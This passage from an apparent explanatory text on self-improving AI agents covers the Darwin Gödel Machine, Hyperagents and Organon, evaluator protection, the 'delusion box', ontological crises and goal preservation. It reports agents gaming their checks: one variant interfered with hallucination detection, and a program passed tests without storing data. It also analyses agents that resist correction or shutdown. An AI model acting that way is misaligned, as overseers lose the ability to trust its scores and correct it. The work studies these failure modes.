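Recent systems use a language model to propose changes and a fixed set of tasks to judge them. The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one agent that writes software, a language model with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each round, the system picks an agent from its archive. That agent reads the logs of its own failures, proposes a feature and adds it to its own code. The system then tests the new version on programming tasks, starting with ten and using more if the version does well.

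Every version that still works and can edit code enters the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent, and every version in the archive has some chance of becoming a parent. This addresses the greenhouse controller's problem with the exposure variable, since an archive would keep the first half until a later version added the second. In one run of the Darwin Gödel Machine, two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents.

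After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real programming problems, compared with 20 per cent for the original. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0 to 38.0 per cent on the 50 tasks used in the search, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark. The original agent scored nearly the same on both sets, so about a third of the gain on the 50 tasks was specific to them, though the rest is still substantial.

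Zhang and colleagues also ran the system with one part removed at a time. When the original agent made all the changes, progress soon levelled off. When the system kept only the latest working version, one bad change made later progress harder. Some of the improvements carried over to other settings. The best agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score. The best agent developed on Polyglot scored 24.5 per cent on SWE-bench, only 4.5 points above the original. When a newer language model replaced the one used during the search, the original agent solved 19.0 per cent of SWE-bench tasks and the improved one solved 59.5 per cent.

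The SWE-bench figures need some caution. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a subset that people had screened to remove unsolvable problems. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4 per cent had tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Epoch AI, a research institute, rates the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). The original and improved agents used the same model and faced the same tests, so these faults are unlikely to explain the whole gain, and the Polyglot results are independent evidence of improvement. But in a self-improving system, a faulty test affects both the reported score and which versions become parents.

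### Making the improver editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the fact that changing its own code is a programming task, so an agent that gets better at programming also gets better at changing itself. A controller that got better at growing tomatoes would not get better at changing its own code. The step that turns failures into instructions for the next change is also fixed, and its designers wrote it for programming.

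Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, a project at Meta, remove that fixed step. A *hyperagent* is one program with two parts. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent rewrites the program, including its own code. The language model's weights, the tasks and the evaluator stay fixed. So does the rule for choosing parents in the main experiments. For a version with score $\alpha$ and $n$ working children, that rule gives a weight of

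$$w = \frac{1}{1+n}\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-\alpha_{\text{mid}})}}$$

where $\alpha_{\text{mid}}$ is the average of the three best scores so far. The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to $w$. A version that scores exactly $\alpha_{\text{mid}}$ and has four children gets a weight of 0.10, while a childless version that scores 0.2 lower gets 0.12. The rule therefore gives weak but untried versions a real chance.

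In one set of runs, hyperagents had to predict whether conferences had accepted research papers and to write reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. The median score on new papers rose from 0 to 0.71, compared with 0.63 for a human-designed reviewing program. The starting score is misleading because the original agent didn't answer in the required format. The error rates in one of the agent's own notes imply that about half of the papers in that set were accepted. Guessing would therefore have scored about 0.5, which puts the gain in judgement closer to 0.2 than to 0.7.

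In the robot task, the agents practised writing rewards for walking forward and then had to write one for raising the robot's body as high as possible. Their median score was 0.372, compared with 0.060 for the original agent. Their rewards usually made the robot jump, which works better than standing tall.

With the meta agent fixed, the medians fell to 0 for papers and 0.213 for the robot. Without an archive, they were 0 and 0.116. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine adapted by hand to the two tasks reached 0.590 and 0.348. With five runs per method, its results did not differ statistically significantly from those of the hyperagents. The editable meta agent therefore replaced some human engineering, but the experiment doesn't show that it did better than the engineers.

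To test transfer, Zhang and colleagues took meta agents from those runs, stopped them from changing further, and gave them 50 rounds to build agents that grade solutions to mathematical Olympiad problems. The resulting agents had a median score of 0.63, while those built by the original meta agent scored 0. Transferring the meta agent without the task agent produced a gain of 0.62, so nearly all the benefit came from the part that makes improvements. The transferred meta agents had added records of past scores and a memory of what they had tried.

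Here too, the original agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format. Hyperagents that could change themselves for 200 rounds reached 0.61 when they started from scratch and 0.64 when they started from transferred agents, a difference that was not significant. The transferred skills clearly gave a head start, but the experiment doesn't show whether they lead to a better final result. Zhang and colleagues say their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement.

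*Predict Before You Modify* (2026), one of the follow-ups to *Hyperagents*, adds a model that forecasts the effect of a proposed change, so that the agent can reconsider the change before testing it. The forecast would help the greenhouse controller, whose tests take two weeks, if the model had some basis for predicting the effects of unfamiliar changes.

### An agent that revises its own internal tests

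*Organon* goes further in one respect by letting its agent revise part of how it evaluates solutions. The agent cannot change the official evaluator, which gives each candidate solution its final score, or the limit of 100 candidates. But it can add its own tests and measurements, and change which candidates it keeps and builds on.

In several tasks, the agent noticed that its measurements were noisy and began to rank candidates by the average of repeated measurements. In a task about packing circles into a square, it found that some programs' results depended on how long they ran, so rerunning the code did not reproduce the best arrangement. It then stored the arrangement and checked that directly, which ended a run of 17 attempts without progress. The agent also sometimes made mistakes in rules it had written. In one task, it accidentally kept the five weakest candidates instead of the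 five strongest. After it corrected the rule, the eventual winner descended from a candidate that the faulty rule had discarded.

The system scored highest of four search methods on all ten programming-contest problems in the trial, and its average score was 20.5 per cent above the next best method's. The final scores came from test cases that the search had not used. The system also produced the fastest code on three of four tasks for graphics processors, but it came last on one of three mathematical problems and third on another. All four methods used the same language model and had the same limit on candidates, but they may have used different total amounts of computing.

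It is hard to tell how much the self-modification contributed. On 14 of the 21 tasks, at least 70 per cent of the improvement came after the agent first revised itself. But the median first revision came after only four of the 100 permitted attempts, so most of the improvement would probably have come after that point anyway. *Organon* leaves controlled comparisons and the transfer of skills between tasks to future work.

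| | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents | Organon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools and working methods | Changed | Changed | Changed |
| Procedure for proposing changes | Partly changed | Changed | Changed |
| Rule for choosing what to build on | Fixed | Fixed in the main experiments | Changed |
| Evaluator | Fixed | Fixed | Internal tests changed, official score fixed |
| Weights of the language model | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
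| Physical sensors | None | None | None |
| Gains in new settings | Other models and another programming benchmark | Grading mathematics | New cases of the same problems only |
| Effect of removing parts | Progress slowed without self-improvement or the archive | Little progress without either | Not tested |

All three systems acquired better ways to work with a given model on given tasks. None could obtain a new kind of physical evidence or decide that the official score measured the wrong thing.

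### What a rising score can hide

A higher average may hide losses. In *Beneath the Surface* (November 2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues tested hyperagents and three other methods of improving an agent's software without changing its model. They used two kinds of starting agent and two benchmarks, one of programming tasks and one of customer-service tasks for a bank. Each of the 16 resulting agents attempted every task eight times.

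All 16 solved some tasks that the original agent had never solved, and failed every time on others that it had solved at least once. In one case with hyperagents, the average success rate on the banking tasks rose from 27.4 to 32.6 per cent. The number of tasks solved at least once rose from 53 to 56 out of 97, with 13 tasks gained and ten lost.

Chance accounts for some of this turnover. An agent with a 10 per cent chance of solving a task will solve it at least once in eight attempts only 57 per cent of the time, so even two identical agents would differ on many hard tasks. The average success rate is less affected by chance, and it rose for 11 of the 16 agents. Eight of those 11 cost more to run per attempt than the originals.

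The study also supports keeping an archive. Wang and colleagues measured how much the descendants of each agent improved in four pools of existing agents. The highest-scoring agent did not produce the largest average improvement in any of the pools. Stricter rules for accepting new versions sometimes discarded useful ones. A test of present performance is therefore a poor guide to which version's descendants will improve most, which is a small, measurable form of the verifier gap.

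### Protecting the rule that approves changes

It is risky for an agent to try to close the gap by improving its own evaluator, as the greenhouse shows. Suppose that in April the controller considers replacing its approval rule with one that accepts every edit, and tests this change like any other. The new rule has no immediate effect on the plants, but the green share rises anyway because the days are getting longer and the leaves are growing, so the old rule approves the replacement.

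One could add a second rule that approves changes to the first, but the agent might then change the second. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues make a similar point about improvement. Adding another level to improve the meta agent would only move the limitation up to that level. They conclude that every real system has some fixed boundary, even if it is only the hardware, the running environment and the objective.

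The simplest way to stop the regress is to prevent the agent from editing the rule that approves its changes. Lenat's protected code did this, and *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* also requires an acceptance rule that the agent can't weaken for its statistical guarantee. A fixed rule is easy to understand, but its errors are permanent. For example, if the rule measures only green leaves, the agent will never learn to value ripe fruit, however much experience it gains.

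A fixed rule also needs enforcement, because a program can edit a file even when instructed not to. Designers can run the evaluator on a separate computer and restrict what the agent can reach. In the *Hyperagents* experiments, the agents ran in isolated containers and had no access to the final test tasks. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these precautions keep the agents from copying the test answers but not from exploiting weaknesses in the scores they train on.

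It does, however, allow someone outside to correct the rule. Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, considers a system that gets no outside input once it has started. An agent in such a system can use feedback to correct its behaviour, but nothing corrects the feedback if it is wrong. Schaul suggests that a program searching for mathematical proofs could work, because a proof checker gives reliable feedback however inventive the program becomes. For wider subjects, he suggests many narrow games with reliable scores and a further critic that decides which games are worth playing. Choosing games is easier than judging everything, but the critic still has to be right, so the problem of correcting wrong feedback now applies to the critic.

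A third approach lets the agent change its approval rule as long as the new rule preserves a constraint. Let $A$ be the set of all edits, together with their test results, that the present rule accepts. The rule may give way to another, $A'$, only if

$$A' \subseteq A$$

which means that the new rule accepts nothing that the old one would reject. A change of rule is also an edit, so $A'$ can accept a further rule $A''$ only if $A$ would have accepted it, and therefore $A''$ also lies within $A$. However many times the agent changes its rule, it never accepts anything that the first rule would have refused.

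By Rice's theorem, no program can decide in every case whether everything one rule accepts is also accepted by another. The agent can avoid this difficulty by only making changes of the form "the old rule, and also this further test". The greater drawback is that the rule can then only become stricter. The controller could add a test for humidity damage, but it could never accept the ripening edit, which lowers the green share. A Gödel machine is more flexible, but it can only adopt a replacement that it can prove worthwhile from its current axioms.

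So an agent can't safely close the verifier gap just by gaining access to its evaluator. If its present standard has to approve any replacement, the replacement inherits its blind spots, but a replacement that needs no approval may be worse. The agent can avoid both problems by using evidence from outside the old evaluator, such as the grower's observation that the tomatoes are ripe.

An agent that edits its own improvement procedure can also break it. *Gödel Agent* (2024) reports 100 trials in which an agent could rewrite this procedure while it worked on mathematics problems. Four per cent of the trials ended unexpectedly, typically because the agent had damaged the procedure, and 14 per cent ended with worse performance than at the start. Performance dropped temporarily in 92 per cent, so the ability to return to an earlier version was important.

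### The delusion box

Even a perfectly protected rule depends on the readings it receives. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau examined this weakness in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They imagined an agent with a *delusion box*, a device the agent can program that sits between the world and its inputs. When the world produces the observation $o$, the agent receives $d(o)$, where $d$ is any function the agent chooses.

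Suppose the agent's objective is to maximize its total reward over $T$ steps, and that it reads each reward, between 0 and 1, from its inputs. It can choose a $d$ that always gives an input with a reward of 1. Its total is then $T$, which no amount of useful work could exceed. This choice fully meets the objective, because the objective refers only to the inputs.

Ring and Orseau compared four kinds of ideal agent. The reward-seeking agent uses the box, and so does the goal-seeking agent if it recognises its goal by its inputs. The prediction-seeking agent uses the box to make its inputs constant. Only the knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting use for the box, because a constant input carries no information. But a controller that sought only knowledge might turn off the heater in January to find out how tomatoes freeze.

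In the greenhouse, a plain green card in front of the camera works as a delusion box. With the card in place, the green share rises to 100 per cent, and the evaluator approves the change. Later edits can't raise the figure further, so the evaluator rejects them all, including the one that would open the vent, and the plants die.

A controller that can't move objects could get the same result by editing the software that calculates the green share. Such an edit might take 10 bits to describe, compared with 60 for the exposure variable, so a search that tries short edits first would find it long before the cause of the damage. A designer could prevent this by forbidding all changes to the camera and its software, but that would also rule out changes to the evaluator's input that extend the agent's senses, such as the card with ethylene-sensitive dye or a detector for curled leaves.

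Less extreme failures have occurred in experiments. In a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang and colleagues scored agents on whether they avoided making up results from tools they had not used. One version got a perfect score by interfering with the detection of made-up results instead of fixing the problem. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) gives the example of a data-storage program that did well on its tests without storing the data, because nobody had made storage a requirement. It describes such shortcuts as exploiting an existing gap between what people want and what the tests require.

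More instruments can make the test harder to cheat. If the evaluator also weighed the harvest, the green card would not be enough, because the controller would have to falsify two independent measurements. Unannounced inspections by the grower would make cheating harder still. But the controller would still be trying to get a high figure from its camera. To reject the card for its own reasons, it would need a goal that refers to the plants.

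## What becomes of an agent's goals when its world model is replaced

A goal can refer to the plants only in the terms of some world model, and a self-modifying agent may replace its model. The controller's makers defined a healthy crop by its green share. Their model contained no other fact about the crop, so it did not distinguish how green the plants looked to the camera from how healthy they were. Suppose the controller eventually develops a better model that includes leaf cells, gases and pathogens (the microbes that cause disease). The new model describes thousands of facts about the crop but has no single variable for the crop's health.

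An agent faces an *ontological crisis* when its new world model lacks the terms of its goal. For example, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that knows classical physics and has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model that doesn't mention atoms, it can no longer calculate the temperature it is supposed to maintain. De Blanc doesn't propose freezing the model, because an agent with a fixed ontology would not be very powerful.

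The greenhouse controller has several ways to restate its goal in the new model:

| Possible goal | Healthy tomatoes | Tomatoes yellowed by ethylene | Yellowed tomatoes behind a green card | Healthy red-leaved lettuce | Green tomatoes with a virus that halves the harvest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The camera reports much green | Met | Not met | Met | Not met | Met |
| The leaves contain much chlorophyll, the green pigment that captures light | Met | Not met | Not met | Met | Met |
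| The plants are free of damage and disease | Met | Not met | Not met | Met | Not met |

The controller has been in only the first two situations, where the three goals agree, so its records can't show which goal its makers meant. If ten kinds of new situation can arise, there are $2^{10}$, or 1,024, ways to decide which of them meet the goal, and each way fits the records equally well.

### De Blanc's translation procedure

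De Blanc proposes a systematic translation for *finite-state models*, which have a fixed number of states that the agent doesn't observe directly. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reading. Two kinds of table describe the model completely. For each action $x$, a table $T^x$ lists the probability of each new state given the old one. A single table $A$ lists the probability of each reading in each state.

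Call the old model $O_0$ and the new one $O_1$. The programmers have written a utility function $U$, which gives every state of $O_0$ a value. The procedure looks for a map $\phi$ that assigns to each new state a probability distribution over old states. It also looks for a map $\psi$ in the other direction. (De Blanc writes $\psi$ as $\phi^{-1}$, though it need not be a true inverse.)

A good pair of maps lets either model do the other's work. Start from a new state, translate it into old states with $\phi$, let the old model predict the effect of action $x$, and translate the result back with $\psi$. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in reverse, and both models should expect similar readings. The procedure therefore chooses the maps that minimise

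$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \psi T_0^x \phi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x \psi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\psi)$$

Here $D$ is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another. For a true distribution $p$ and an approximation $q$ it is $\sum p\log_2(p/q)$. It is zero if the two are the same, and infinite if $q$ rules out something that $p$ allows. For whole tables, one adds up the divergences of the columns. (The printed formula has an extra factor in the two terms for readings, which makes the tables impossible to multiply, but de Blanc's text makes the intended terms clear.)

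The search begins with random maps and keeps adjusting them as long as the score improves. The value of a new state $s$ is then the average value of the old states it corresponds to:

$$U_1(s) = \sum_{r} \phi(r \mid s)\, U(r)$$

De Blanc's one worked example is an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The best result of ten searches was this:

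| New cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corresponding old cell | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 3 | 4 |
| Value if the goal was the right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Value if the goal had been old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The goal of standing at the right end carries over as most people would expect. De Blanc considers it barely plausible that the agent should instead stop one cell short of the end because the corridor is longer than it thought.

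The result in the last row, which adds a different goal to de Blanc's example, is harder to accept. The middle cell is worth half as much as cell 2, even though the agent knows where it is standing. The agent is unsure what "cell 2" means in a corridor of five cells, and it couldn't find out by exploring the corridor. De Blanc recognises this difficulty when he distinguishes uncertainty about which model is correct from uncertainty about which state the world is in, and he suggests that one might want to remove the distinction.

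### Where the translation fails

The search found several locally best maps, and different maps can give different goals. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is too slow for large models. The method also assumes that the actions and the possible sensor readings stay the same, so it can't handle a controller that has just acquired an ethylene detector.

A more serious failure occurs when readings are misleading. The old greenhouse model has two states, healthy and sick, which the camera always shows as green and yellow. The new model adds a third state, a sick crop hidden behind a green card. In this simplified example, waiting is the only action, and nothing changes while the controller waits. The hidden crop always gives a green reading. A map that sends it to "sick" predicts a yellow reading, so its score is infinitely bad. The best map sends the hidden crop to "healthy" with certainty,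 for a total score of 2 bits. The translated goal then gives a sick crop behind a card the same value as a healthy one.

The result improves if the controller can also take the card down. The old model predicts no effect, whereas the new one predicts that a yellow crop will appear. The best map is then a compromise that sends the hidden crop to "healthy" with a probability of about 0.7, so hiding a sick crop would still raise its value from 0 to about 0.7.

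De Blanc requires the map to depend only on the structure of the two models and to ignore the labels on their states. This is a natural requirement for a general method, but in the greenhouse it excludes the label "healthy", which was the only thing in the old model that reflected what the makers wanted. The model's structure represents only what the camera would show.

### Keeping the goal in its old terms

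The crisis would not arise if the goal referred only to readings, because the set of possible readings stays the same when the model changes. AIXI, for example, maximises the numbers it receives through a reward channel. De Blanc finds this approach unsatisfactory because an agent's builders care about changes in the world, and any reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may try to manipulate, as the delusion box illustrates. A goal over readings also makes no use of an agent's better understanding, so a controller that knew all about ethylene would still count a green card as a perfect crop.

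The designer could instead use the new model to make forecasts and the old one only to evaluate them. But the forecasts must then be in the old model's terms. If the new model supplies predicted readings, the goal is again defined over readings. If it has to supply the old model's states, its own states must be translated into them, which is the problem de Blanc's map was meant to solve.

In a stricter version, the agent also uses the old terms for forecasting. *Ontology identification*, an article on the forum LessWrong, considers an agent with unlimited computing power whose goal is to turn as much matter as possible into diamond. The goal seems exact, because diamond consists of carbon atoms that are each bound to four others. In the example, the programmers know nothing of nuclear physics and let the agent consider only worlds made of indivisible atoms. When the agent sees the results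 of quantum experiments, its simplest permitted explanation is an enormous computer, built from indivisible atoms, that simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the agent's camera. The agent would then try to increase the amount of diamond in the world outside that computer, and it is hard to guess what it would do to our world.

### Finding the goal's objects inside a learned model

Intuitively, the diamond-making agent should instead accept nuclear physics and reinterpret "carbon atom" as a six-proton nucleus and its electrons. *Ontology identification* calls this utility rebinding and reports that nobody has a formula for it.

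AIXI in its usual form shows why the search is hard. Its hypotheses are arbitrary programs that predict the next reading. One of them may contain a perfect model of every atom in the room, but there is no general rule for finding the atoms in the program. This problem can arise long before an agent discovers any new physics, because a more efficient representation of familiar objects is enough to cause it. In the double-pendulum experiment by Boyuan Chen and colleagues, for example, nobody could interpret two of the variables the network found.

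The article suggests restricting the agent to hypotheses in a language that people can search, such as models of what causes what. A program could then look for diamond by its description (things bound to four similar things in a certain pattern) or by its effects (whatever causes pictures of diamonds), and repeat the search after every change of model. Such a language can still be general enough to account for any computable sequence of readings. But this generality means the best hypothesis may be a causal network that simulates some other program, in which nothing is recognisable as diamond again.

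For the greenhouse, "whatever causes green readings" would include the card. "Whatever caused the green readings of the first sixty days" is better because it refers to the leaves, but it doesn't specify whether their colour, their chlorophyll or the condition of their cells matters.

*Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a thesis from the University of Tartu, argues that ontology identification covers many problems of different difficulty. One broad group concerns granularity, the level of detail in a model. In the greenhouse, for example, a goal set in whole degrees still works with a thermometer that reads in hundredths, because the controller can round. A goal about the crop is harder to carry over to a model of cells, because it requires a rule for how many damaged cells make a plant unhealthy. The hardest cases are those in which the goal refers to something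 that turns out not to exist.

### Model splintering

The ether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light, is a well-known case of this last kind. Stuart Armstrong uses it as an example in *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), an interview on the podcast AXRP. His term *model splintering* refers to the breakdown of the features or concepts on which someone has built a goal. The term covers breakdowns caused by changes in the world as well as those caused by new theories. If red-leaved lettuce arrived in the greenhouse, "healthy means green" would splinter even if the controller had learned no biology.

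The idea has a simple formal version. Let $R$ be the old goal, and let $q$ turn a description in the new model into one in the old model by leaving out the added detail. A new goal $R^*$ extends the old one if

$$R^*(s) = R(q(s))$$

for every situation $s$ of the kinds that the old model covered. The goal splinters if two simple extensions disagree about a situation that can now occur. The word "simple" is necessary, because otherwise a rule such as "green, except on the third of May" would also count as an extension and every goal would splinter under every change. Some refinements do no harm. If the new camera software distinguishes light green from dark green and all healthy leaves are one or the other, the controller can add the two shares together.

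A goal can also splinter unnoticed if the model changes in small steps. Suppose the controller first learns to recognise objects by colour alone, in a house that now contains lettuce, painted pots and green cards. The only simple extension of its goal is to count green things. When it later adds leaf cells to the model, that goal carries over unambiguously. Yet the original records, described directly in terms of cells, fit the health of the leaves just as well as their colour. The controller should therefore test each proposed goal against the original records as well as the latest translation of its goal.

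The problem extends to rules meant to keep an agent safe, such as a penalty for changing the world more than its task requires. Naiff and Goel (2023) point out in *Low-impact agency* that the agent has to calculate its impact with its own world model, so the meaning of "low impact" can change with the model. They compare this to a person who loses religious faith and no longer thinks that private blasphemy has serious consequences.

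Naiff and Goel also see an incentive for the agent to tamper with its model. If an impact rule penalised the greenhouse controller for harming plants, the controller could avoid the penalty by adopting a model in which its heater has no effect on them. In 2023 they wrote that they knew of little work connecting either problem to impact rules.

### Carrying over the reasons, or asking

The makers wanted green leaves because green plants bear tomatoes, and they wanted tomatoes to sell. If the controller had a record of these reasons, it could reject the green card, which yields nothing to sell, and accept the ripening of fruit at the end of the season. *Reward splintering for AI design*, a post on the Alignment Forum, proposes a similar approach using meta-preferences, which are preferences about how to extend one's values to new cases. They include consistency, simplicity, respect for the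 individual, conservatism and analogy with other values. Where several extensions remain possible, the post recommends a conservative mix of them.

One such mix ranks each action by its worst result under any candidate goal. Suppose the controller's candidates are a high green share, much chlorophyll in the leaves, and a large harvest. The controller rejects the card because it does badly on chlorophyll. Opening the vent on cold nights does well on all three. But the controller also rejects ripening the last tomatoes, because that lowers the green share, so the mix is sometimes no better than the original goal. Recorded reasons help more, but they have the same weakness, because they too are phrased in terms of some model. "Tomatoes to sell" may splinter when the grower starts selling seeds.

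An agent could instead treat the translation as uncertain and ask people about cases where the candidate goals conflict. With eight candidates, three well-chosen yes-or-no questions can be enough, since each answer may eliminate half of the remaining goals. A grower shown the table of possible goals would reject the card at once.

*Ontology identification* recommends this approach but raises two difficulties. First, the agent has to find the people to ask. If its instructions define programmers as beings made of carbon atoms, and its new model contains only quantum fields, the same crisis arises when it tries to identify them. Second, some of the questions concern values, and people may not have decided on the answers. For example, carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two more neutrons, and physics doesn't determine whether it counts as carbon for an agent that loves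 diamonds. The article compares this to the question of how much people should care about chimpanzees, which have some but not all of the mental abilities that people value in one another. The grower must also understand what the controller is asking, which is a separate problem.

Still, asking has a decisive advantage because it brings in information that neither model contains. Both models describe the greenhouse, but the right translation depends on what the makers wanted. *Implications of automated ontology identification*, another Alignment Forum post, raises the same problem for methods that would learn the translation from a small set of objective questions with known answers. If the correct translation depends on human values and the data contain only facts, the values must have come from somewhere else. A commenter replies that the assumption that a true boundary exists supplied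 them. In the greenhouse, that assumption would guarantee that one of the three candidate goals is right, but not show which one.

### Whether an agent would protect its goal

So far the controller has tried to keep its goal but has had trouble specifying it. A self-modifying agent might also replace its goal with an easier one. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that intelligent systems would avoid this, because an agent is more likely to achieve its goal if its future self still pursues it. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows that this argument depends on how the agent values its future.

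In their model, the agent chooses two things at each step: an action in the world and the utility function it will have at the next step. Let $u_t$ be its utility function at step $t$, let $h_k$ be the history of actions and readings up to step $k$, and let $\gamma$ be a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later utility count for less. A *hedonistic* agent judges each future moment by the goal it will have by then, so it maximises

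$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{k+1}(h_k)\right]$$

The other two kinds of agent judge the whole future by the present goal:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_t(h_k)\right]$$

When forecasting the future, an *ignorant* agent assumes that its present policy will keep choosing its actions however it changes itself, while a *realistic* agent takes into account that it will act differently once changed.

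Suppose the controller scores 0.7 a night by its present goal and $\gamma$ is 0.9, so its future nights are worth 7 in total. If it switched to a goal that gives 1 whatever happens, it would neglect the crop, and by the old goal its nights would be worth 0.1 each, or 1 in total.

| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of switching | Attitude to switching | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 7 | 10 | Eager | Caring only about its own survival |
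| Ignorant | 7 | 7 | Indifferent | Damaging itself by accident |
| Realistic | 7 | 1 | Averse | Resisting correction |

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the hedonistic case with a chess program that discovers a bug in its text interface. By typing a command instead of a move, it can set its own utility to 1 forever, after which its only goal may be to stop anyone from changing it back. Their main theorem is that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts chooses actions that are just as good by the original goal. A successor that did worse after some possible reading would have a lower expected value, so an optimal agent would not choose it. The agent can still make changes that leave its behaviour equally good, such as speeding up its code. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), by Bill Hibbard, had already shown that an agent that changes itself only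 for a strict gain will keep its utility function. Everitt and colleagues extend the result to agents that break ties in any way.

The theorem describes an idealised agent that knows exactly what each change to itself will do and can make any change at any time. It also assumes that neither the agent's beliefs about the world nor its utility depend on whether it has modified itself. The theorem protects the agent's goal, but not the readings the agent uses to judge whether it has met that goal. The chess program would not rewrite its utility function, but it might still rewrite the chessboard software so that it appeared to win.

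The theorem doesn't cover an ontological crisis, because every utility function in it is defined on histories of actions and readings, whose terms never change. In the greenhouse, a realistic controller would want to keep its present goal when it adopts the model with cells and gases. But that goal doesn't assign values to states described in the new terms, so the controller can't use it to choose between colour, chlorophyll and freedom from disease, all of which count as keeping the goal. Omohundro's argument explains why the agent would want to translate its goal faithfully, but not which translation is faithful.

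Everitt and colleagues list some drawbacks of aversion to change. If the makers wrote the wrong goal, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they meant the agent to learn its goal gradually by changing its utility function, the agent will want to stop learning and keep the goal it has. It may also remove any part of its program that makes it explore, because exploration usually lowers the utility it expects. The controller, for example, could delete the venting test that would have revealed the cause of the yellowing.

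### How small errors grow

No real agent always finds the best action. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) uses the same model but gives the agent four kinds of imperfection. Utility lies between 0 and 1 at each step, so an agent can lose at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 if $\gamma = 0.99$. The bounds below are for the worst case, with one step per night.

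| Imperfection | Limit on the loss | Example | Does the limit grow over time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's first choice is up to $\varepsilon$ worse than the best | $\min\left(\dfrac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\ \dfrac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$ at step $t$ | With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a ten-thousandth of the maximum on the first night and all of it by night 918 | Yes |
| Its utility function is off by up to $\varepsilon$ | $\dfrac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$ | With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, 2 per cent of the maximum | No |
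| Its probabilities are off by up to $\varepsilon$ | $\dfrac{2}{1-\gamma} - \dfrac{2}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}$ | With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, 99.5 per cent | No |
| It discounts the future too heavily | A longer formula | With 0.99 in place of a correct 0.999, about 87 per cent | No |

The first limit grows because of discounting. Suppose the controller is choosing a successor, and one candidate will tend the crop perfectly for 917 nights and then abandon it forever. The loss on night 918 is the full 100, but discounted to tonight it is $100 \times 0.99^{917}$, or slightly less than 0.01. This is within the controller's existing error, so it might choose this successor. In general, a loss of $\delta$ at step $t$ is discounted to $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ at the start. Since the agent's initial error is at most $\varepsilon$, $\delta$ can be as large as $\varepsilon/\gamma^{t-1}$.

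With $\gamma = 0.99$, the limit doubles about every 69 nights. A more short-sighted agent can deteriorate faster. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the initial error is again a ten-thousandth of the maximum, the limit reaches the maximum by night 89. Someone who really cares that little about the distant future needn't worry, because the total discounted loss never exceeds $\varepsilon$. But this deterioration is a problem for a designer who used discounting only to make the calculations manageable and wants the greenhouse to work in three years' time.

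The other imperfections don't get worse through self-modification, because an agent that optimises perfectly keeps choosing successors that are best by its own nearly correct knowledge. Tětek and colleagues conclude that self-modification seems less dangerous for such agents. They are right about the added danger, but the total losses can still be enormous. An error of one percentage point in the agent's probabilities allows a loss of up to 99.5 per cent of the maximum, whether or not the agent can modify itself, and they prove that this limit is at most twice the true worst case. For a controller whose model leaves out ethylene, wrong beliefs may do far more harm in the first year than a slow drift in its goals.

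These results are also theorems about idealised agents, and they show what can happen rather than what usually happens. They share the assumptions of Everitt and colleagues' model and also assume that the error has a strict upper limit, that the agent runs forever, and that nobody outside corrects it. In these theorems, self-modification is also separate from the agent's other actions, whereas an embedded agent such as the controller could change itself by accident. Tětek and colleagues suspect that more realistic kinds of error would produce similar growth, but they haven't proved it.

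Experiments with self-improving software provide only indirect evidence about these theorems. The Darwin Gödel Machine and the hyperagents could not change the official score used to evaluate them, so they had no opportunity to protect or abandon that goal. Some of the *Gödel Agent* trials left the agent worse at mathematics than when it started, but the runs were short and the loss was one of skill, so they don't test whether goals decay or how fast.

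The grower could interrupt the decay by restoring a program within $\varepsilon$ of the best every 30 nights. The theorem would then apply afresh each time, and with the figures in the table, the expected loss would stay below 0.014 out of 100. But the controller would have to accept the restoration, and a realistic agent, whose goal doesn't decay, has a reason to refuse any correction that changes its goal.

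## Whether people can follow and correct an agent whose concepts differ from theirs

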